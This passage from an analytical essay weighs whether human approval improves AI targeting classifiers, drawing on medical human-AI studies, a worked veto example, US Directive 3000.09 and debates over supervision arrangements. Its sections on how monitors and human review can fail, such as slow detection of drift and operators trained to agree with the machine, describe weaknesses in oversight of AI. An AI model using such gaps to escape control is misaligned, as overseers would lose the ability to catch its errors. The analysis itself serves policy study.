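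*Black Box Warfare* tested military personnel with the most realistic aid but reported no score for the aid alone. The two cadet experiments used advice that was right only about half of the time. Dzindolet's aid was right more often, but the participants were college students. For people in military training, the Australian results come closest to a three-way comparison of people alone, the aid alone, and people with the aid. In the clear footage, cadets averaged about 77% accuracy with labels and 78% without them, while the labels were right about half of the time. The cadets with labels were far more accurate than the labels alone only because the researchers had made the labels so inaccurate.

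A better classifier could reverse that result even if the cadets behaved the same way. If the labels had been right 90% of the time and the cadets had still ignored them, the cadets would have scored about 12 points below the machine alone. They might instead have learned to trust the labels and caught some of the errors, but none of these experiments tested soldiers with a classifier that accurate.

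## What the medical evidence implies for supervising a targeting classifier

The soldier experiments did not include a targeting classifier that was usually right, so the case against requiring human approval has to borrow its evidence from medicine. It runs in four steps:

1. A clinician who sees a strong classifier's output and then makes the final decision often scores below the classifier alone.
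2. Deciding whether something is a target is also classification.
3. A person who must approve a strong targeting classifier's choices will therefore probably add more errors than they remove.
4. Errors in targeting kill people, so a rule that requires human approval may cost lives.

The argument deserves a serious answer. It is weaker than it looks, mainly because a veto changes which errors a person can make.

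### From assisted clinicians to a veto

The claim about clinicians holds for many of the studies in which the AI was more accurate than they were. In the prostate experiment, for example, radiologists overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. But those radiologists could change an answer in either direction. A person who can only approve or reject a classifier's targets can prevent wrongful strikes and block lawful ones, but cannot add a wrongful strike that the classifier would not have made.

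Some of the harm that clinicians did therefore has no counterpart in supervising a targeting classifier. The prostate radiologists assisted by AI had lower specificity than the AI alone, so on balance they added false alarms. The equivalent in targeting would be selecting extra people to attack, which a supervisor with only a veto cannot do.

A veto can still lead to deaths indirectly. A ship's crew may die if they decline to shoot down a real missile, and a fighter who escapes may kill someone later. A lawful target may also move next to civilians before a person approves the strike. Engineers may settle for a looser threshold if they know that a person will check every output, much as some radiologists may have read mammograms less carefully because CAD would check their work. Medical trials cannot show how large these effects would be for a weapon.

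Classification is also only part of target identification. A program can learn to tell a tank from a truck, but whether an attack on the tank is lawful also depends on proportionality, which requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military advantage. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the British air marshal Brian Burridge as saying that a person at the end of the chain was expected to make this last assessment.

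The nearest medical parallel is the management trial, on choosing tests and treatments. Physicians with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone, so a person will not necessarily improve on the machine just because a task calls for judgement. However, experts in the trial had listed beforehand which answers deserved credit, and an officer considering a strike near a market has no such list.

### Whether fielded classifiers beat trained people

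The argument applies only if the classifier is more accurate than the people who would supervise it. In Vaccaro's pooled analysis, people and AI together did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, but better than either alone when the people were stronger.

Little data on the accuracy of targeting systems is public. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while the Pentagon's Maven system did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. If that gap still exists, the medical results would support keeping people in charge. But the figures are more than two years old and cover only tanks, and newer software may have closed the gap.

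The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a report on military AI in October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the GAO surveyed ten officials building ten of more than 300 AI weapons and tools. Some of the ten projects identify targets automatically. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. The survey was about how teams managed the projects, so it cannot show how often the software is wrong.

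In some military tasks the machine is plainly better. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because manual correction makes a crash more likely. The Navy can be confident that the computer does better because a launch is much the same manoeuvre every time and everyone on deck can see whether it succeeded. That kind of proof is much harder to get for strikes.

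Human accuracy in identifying targets may not be high either. Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People*, which begins with a 27-hour firefight his Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009. The title is a reminder that soldiers also misidentify people without a machine's help.

### A veto that lowers accuracy and halves wrongful strikes

Human review may be worth keeping even if the classifier is more accurate than the person, because it can reduce the number of wrongful approvals. In an invented example, a classifier examines 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are lawful targets. It flags 90 of the lawful targets and 36 of the other 900 candidates. A person then reviews the 126 flags and approves 60 of the 90 and 18 of the 36. The review lowers overall accuracy from 95.4% to 94.2%, but it also halves the number of wrongful approvals from 36 to 18.

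| | Machine alone | Machine with a person's veto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawful targets struck | 90 | 60 |
| Lawful targets let go | 10 | 40 |
| Wrongful strikes | 36 | 18 |
| Others correctly left alone | 864 | 882 |
| Correct decisions | 954 | 942 |

The person corrected 18 of the machine's errors but overruled 30 of its right answers, so accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.2%. By the measure used in the medical studies, the machine did better alone, but the person's changes cut wrongful strikes by half.

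The veto prevents 18 wrongful strikes but lets 30 more lawful targets go, so it is worth having if a wrongful strike is more than about 1.7 times (30/18) as bad as letting a lawful target go. Most people would probably put the ratio well above that.

If the ratio is high enough, however, commanders would do better to attack none of the candidates. They would let all 100 lawful targets go but make no wrongful strikes. Using the machine with a veto, they would strike 60 lawful targets but also make 18 wrongful strikes. That is better than attacking nothing only if a wrongful strike is less than 60/18, or about 3.3, times as bad as letting a lawful target go. At the ratio of 20 to 1 assumed earlier for killing a civilian, nobody should use this classifier to choose targets, with or without a veto, even though the veto improves it.

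Halving the wrongful strikes is also weak evidence of good judgement, because tossing a coin for each flag would halve them too, while keeping about 45 of the lawful targets. The person in the example kept 60, about 15 more than the coin would.

A stricter threshold might do better than the person's veto. The machine alone would beat the veto if the stricter setting flagged 70 lawful targets and only 18 others, but not if it flagged just 50 lawful targets along with those 18. A fair test would therefore compare the veto with the machine alone at the threshold that gives the same number of wrongful strikes, as Norwegian researchers did when they compared AI with radiologists at equal specificity.

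### Where the clinic and the battlefield differ

A biopsy can settle whether a patient had cancer. After most strikes, nobody establishes with similar certainty who or what the weapon hit, and candidates that a person rejected may never be investigated. This makes it hard to verify that a classifier is more accurate in the field than the people it would replace, which weakens the case for AI alone. Radiologists in the Swedish trial could find out what happened to the women they recalled. Human supervision of targeting is weaker without such feedback, because an officer who never learns which approvals were mistakes has little chance of learning when to overrule the classifier.

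Unlike a tumour, an enemy can also try to fool the software, by disguising vehicles or imitating civilian behaviour. A trick that works on one copy of a classifier will work on every copy, which is a reason to want a person whose mistakes differ from the machine's.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, challenges this reasoning in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. If a situation is too novel for a model trained on extensive operational data, he asks, why would a single operator under extreme time pressure do better? He is right that novelty doesn't by itself favour the person. But the operator only has to notice that an object is odd and hold fire, not identify it correctly. Engineers can also build a classifier that abstains on unfamiliar inputs, although a clever opponent will look for unfamiliar inputs that the classifier will treat as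 familiar.

Lack of time counts against human review. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment spent nearly three minutes on each patient and still gained nothing from the AI on average. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, points to weapons that have to respond faster than any person can, such as systems that defend ships. Aegis, a naval system dating from the 1970s, can track and engage more than 100 targets at once. But a planned strike on a building may leave hours for review. If reviewers have only seconds for each planned strike, that is probably because commanders want to process so many.

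One reason for human review is that the person may know things the machine does not. Santoro thinks this advantage is smaller than it seems. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers have to judge each white van they see by its movements, timing and distance from known dangers. He argues that if such cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers could in principle put them into a model. That may be true of how a van moves, but it is less likely to be true of a phone call from a villager who says that a wedding party is on the road. Still, extra information doesn't guarantee a benefit. Radiologists who had the patient's history, which the chest X-ray program lacked, gained no more from the program than radiologists without it.

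Human approval gives little protection when the person and the machine rely on the same bad information. This may apply to one of the worst incidents of the 2026 war with Iran. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, says the Pentagon had announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The announcement does not establish whether AI had any part in selecting the school, or what the people who reviewed the strike knew. In Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), the US Army officer Matthew Fecteau blames outdated intelligence rather than AI, but this is his own inference, not an official finding.

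False alarms and misses also do unequal harm. In attacks on people, a false alarm is usually worse than a miss, and false alarms are the errors a veto reduces. In missile defence, as in cancer screening, a miss is usually worse.

Santoro wants commanders to set the balance between the two errors in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, instead of leaving it to each operator under pressure. That is sensible, and commanders who set the classifier's threshold beforehand can still let a person veto individual targets.

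### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy does not prescribe one form of supervision. The main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Santoro's essay points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every use of force.

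According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The phrase about human judgement has no agreed definition, and in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described it as deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances.

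Even the requirement that an operator select the targets is unclear in some cases. Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. Just Security notes that it is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks. If they may, the drones identify the individual tanks, although a person chose the formation.

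The 2023 revision made the directive's review process more detailed. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023), the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles for AI and a flowchart of the decisions officials must make. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, called the revised directive an inadequate response to their ethical, legal, accountability and security risks.

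The 2023 text may not be the latest. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year.

Military doctrine is also moving away from individual approval. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting principles without announcing them. NDTV reports that the principles describe a current practice in which a human initiates actions and future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

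### Four ways to supervise a classifier

Monitoring and individual approval are not the only choices. Each arrangement in the table has at least a rough medical counterpart.

| Arrangement | In targeting | Medical counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veto | A person approves or rejects each target that the classifier nominates | Radiologists reviewing the "extra high risk" warnings in MASAI |
| Separate judgements | A person judges candidates without seeing the classifier's output, and a fixed rule combines the two answers | ScreenTrustCAD and Zöller's pooled diagnoses |
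| Triage by confidence | The classifier's score decides which candidates a person judges | Decision referral in breast screening |
| Monitoring | People watch the system's overall results and can stop it | Audits of interval cancers |

The MASAI results are encouraging for a human veto, because radiologists rejected most of the program's strongest warnings and presumably prevented many false alarms. Experts can therefore filter the output of a classifier that raises many false alarms. But nobody knows yet how many of the women whose warnings were rejected had cancer. These radiologists were also experienced and could refer doubtful cases to a colleague. The planted-error experiments are less encouraging, since doctors accepted wrong outputs on cases they would probably have got right alone. In targeting, such errors would be wrongful strikes that a veto failed to stop.

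The strongest medical evidence of synergy comes from studies that kept human and AI judgements separate. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a person who never saw the classifier's flags would pick out 80 of the 100 lawful targets and 45 of the other 900 candidates. If the person's mistakes were independent of the classifier's, and a strike required both to agree, about 72 lawful targets and 2 wrongful strikes would remain, compared with 60 and 18 under the veto in that example.

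The real improvement would be smaller, because the same things fool people and machines. A camera that looks like a rifle could mislead both. If the person also wrongly picked half of the machine's 36 false targets, there would still be 18 wrongful strikes. The medical evidence also comes from studies of different rules. In ScreenTrustCAD, suspicion from any one reader could send a mammogram for further discussion, while a weapon would need to require agreement. The West Point cadets identified each aircraft before they saw the machine's advice, but they could then change their answers, so their experiment did not test such a rule. The method also takes time, because the person has to examine candidates without knowing which the machine has flagged.

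In breast screening, simulations suggest that AI alone could clear mammograms with very low scores while missing few cancers. A targeting classifier could similarly discard candidates it rates as almost certainly not targets, which can lose a lawful target but cannot cause a wrongful strike. Letting the classifier alone approve strikes on candidates with very high scores is far more dangerous, because a strike is not followed by another test, as a recall for a very high AI score is in breast screening.

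The chest X-ray researchers calculated that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who had not seen its prediction. They treated a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm. For attacks on people, those weights would have to be reversed, and the AI might then be able to decide a much smaller share of cases alone. The method also depends on realistic scores. The chest X-ray program's scores were often too high even on ordinary hospital cases, and an enemy who changes tactics can make a once reliable score misleading.

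Commanders can also sort cases by situation instead of by score. Davidovic describes how the commander of an Aegis ship can choose a high level of autonomy for one kind of threat and require human approval for another, depending partly on where the ship is. For example, the commander might let the system decide whether to fire on an incoming missile in open sea, but require a person to approve firing on an aircraft near a civilian air route.

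Santoro recommends that operators watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as unusual outputs or a drift in the pattern of attacks, and step in when they see them. None of the medical trials described earlier compared this kind of monitoring with a review of each case, so the medical evidence neither supports nor undermines the recommendation.

Monitors would be slow to detect a rise in the rate of wrongful strikes. Suppose that 5 in every 100 strikes are normally wrongful and that a change in the enemy's tactics doubles the rate. Over the next 100 strikes, monitors should see about 10 wrongful ones instead of 5. Chance alone moves a count of 5 by about 2 in either direction, so the doubling would only just stand out. By then those wrongful strikes would already have happened, and monitors would know about them only if someone had established what each strike hit. They could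 notice a sudden jump in the number of flagged targets much sooner, because counting them requires no investigation.

The Pentagon may not be ready to rely on monitoring. KJZZ reports that three of the ten officials in the GAO survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the responsible AI office had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

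Monitoring and individual approval can work together. Santoro objects to using last-minute approval as the main safeguard when the operator knows no more than the system does. The language-model trials give this objection some support, since physicians who read the same vignette as the model did not usually improve on its answers. MASAI is a counterexample to any broader claim that experts cannot usefully overrule a machine.

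### What the main positions rest on

Davidovic makes the most direct argument against mandatory approval. She says that if a weapon works better without a person in the loop, it is very hard to justify adding one for safety. She cites no medical studies, although they would have given her measured examples of people making a strong machine less accurate. They would also have complicated her argument, because whether a machine works better depends on what is measured. In the veto example, removing the person leads to more correct decisions but also more wrongful deaths.

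Her second argument is that testing can lead developers to shape operators to agree with the machine. Developers test a weapon together with its operators and change the display or the training whenever operators wrongly reject good outputs. She imagines operators who distrust a classifier when a target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. The developers remove the distracting detail, and the operators' scores improve because they now accept the classifier's correct answers. It is fair to call this an illusion of control if the operators can no longer recognise a real school bus.

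In *The Devil You Don't Know*, a US National Intelligence University monograph on intelligence analysts, Hood (2023) recommends that managers judge an AI system by the results that people and AI achieve together, as well as by the AI's own error rate. In his experiments, experienced professionals were more accurate when they could choose how much explanation the AI gave, whichever level they chose. The recommendation fits the medical evidence, because a score for the AI alone does not predict how well a clinician will do with its help. But if Davidovic is right, developers could raise the joint score by teaching operators to agree with the AI, and the operators would then do little to catch errors that the test did not include. Testers could check for this by planting errors, as the medical researchers did.

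Hood gives two examples from medicine. One is the score that Virginia Apgar proposed in 1953 for judging a newborn's health, in which a doctor rates each of five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone, from 0 to 2. The other is an experiment in which people read about physicians and thought better of those who consulted a human expert than of those who used a computer aid. The experiment helps to explain why a professional might avoid a machine's advice, but neither example shows whether the advice would make the professional more accurate.

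Santoro and Kahn cite no medical studies either. Kahn says that just putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, and she sees automation bias as the chief danger. She is more hopeful than Davidovic that this can be improved, because armed forces can control how their people train and can test systems in ways that most employers cannot. The trial in Pakistan is a reason for caution, because wrong advice still misled physicians after 20 hours of AI training.

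Other defenders of human control rely on law and responsibility. DiNapoli, an American military lawyer, thinks the Pentagon should stop talking about a human "in the loop", because the phrase doesn't specify how good a person's involvement must be and ignores the choices people make earlier. He would instead require meaningful human control over how the military develops, selects and attacks targets, and let the military meet that standard by different means at different stages. Human Rights Watch also objects to autonomous weapons on legal and ethical grounds. If the law requires a person to judge proportionality, or if it is wrong for a machine to decide who dies, that remains so even if the machine makes fewer mistakes. The medical results are therefore relevant only when defenders also promise that human approval will reduce errors.

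Santoro replies that responsibility can extend to everyone who designs, buys, tests or deploys a system. Military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and he would apply the same distinctions to an engineer who ignored a known fault or an official who bought a system without checking it. This would close part of the gap, but not in cases where everyone acted carefully and the classifier still selected the wrong person. However, a soldier who misreads an ambiguous scene in good faith may also escape punishment.

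Requiring a person to approve strikes identifies someone to hold responsible. But that person may have had only a few seconds to decide, the same data as the machine, and no record of its past mistakes. Blaming them for a mistaken strike would satisfy the demand for a responsible human without giving anyone a realistic chance to prevent the mistake.
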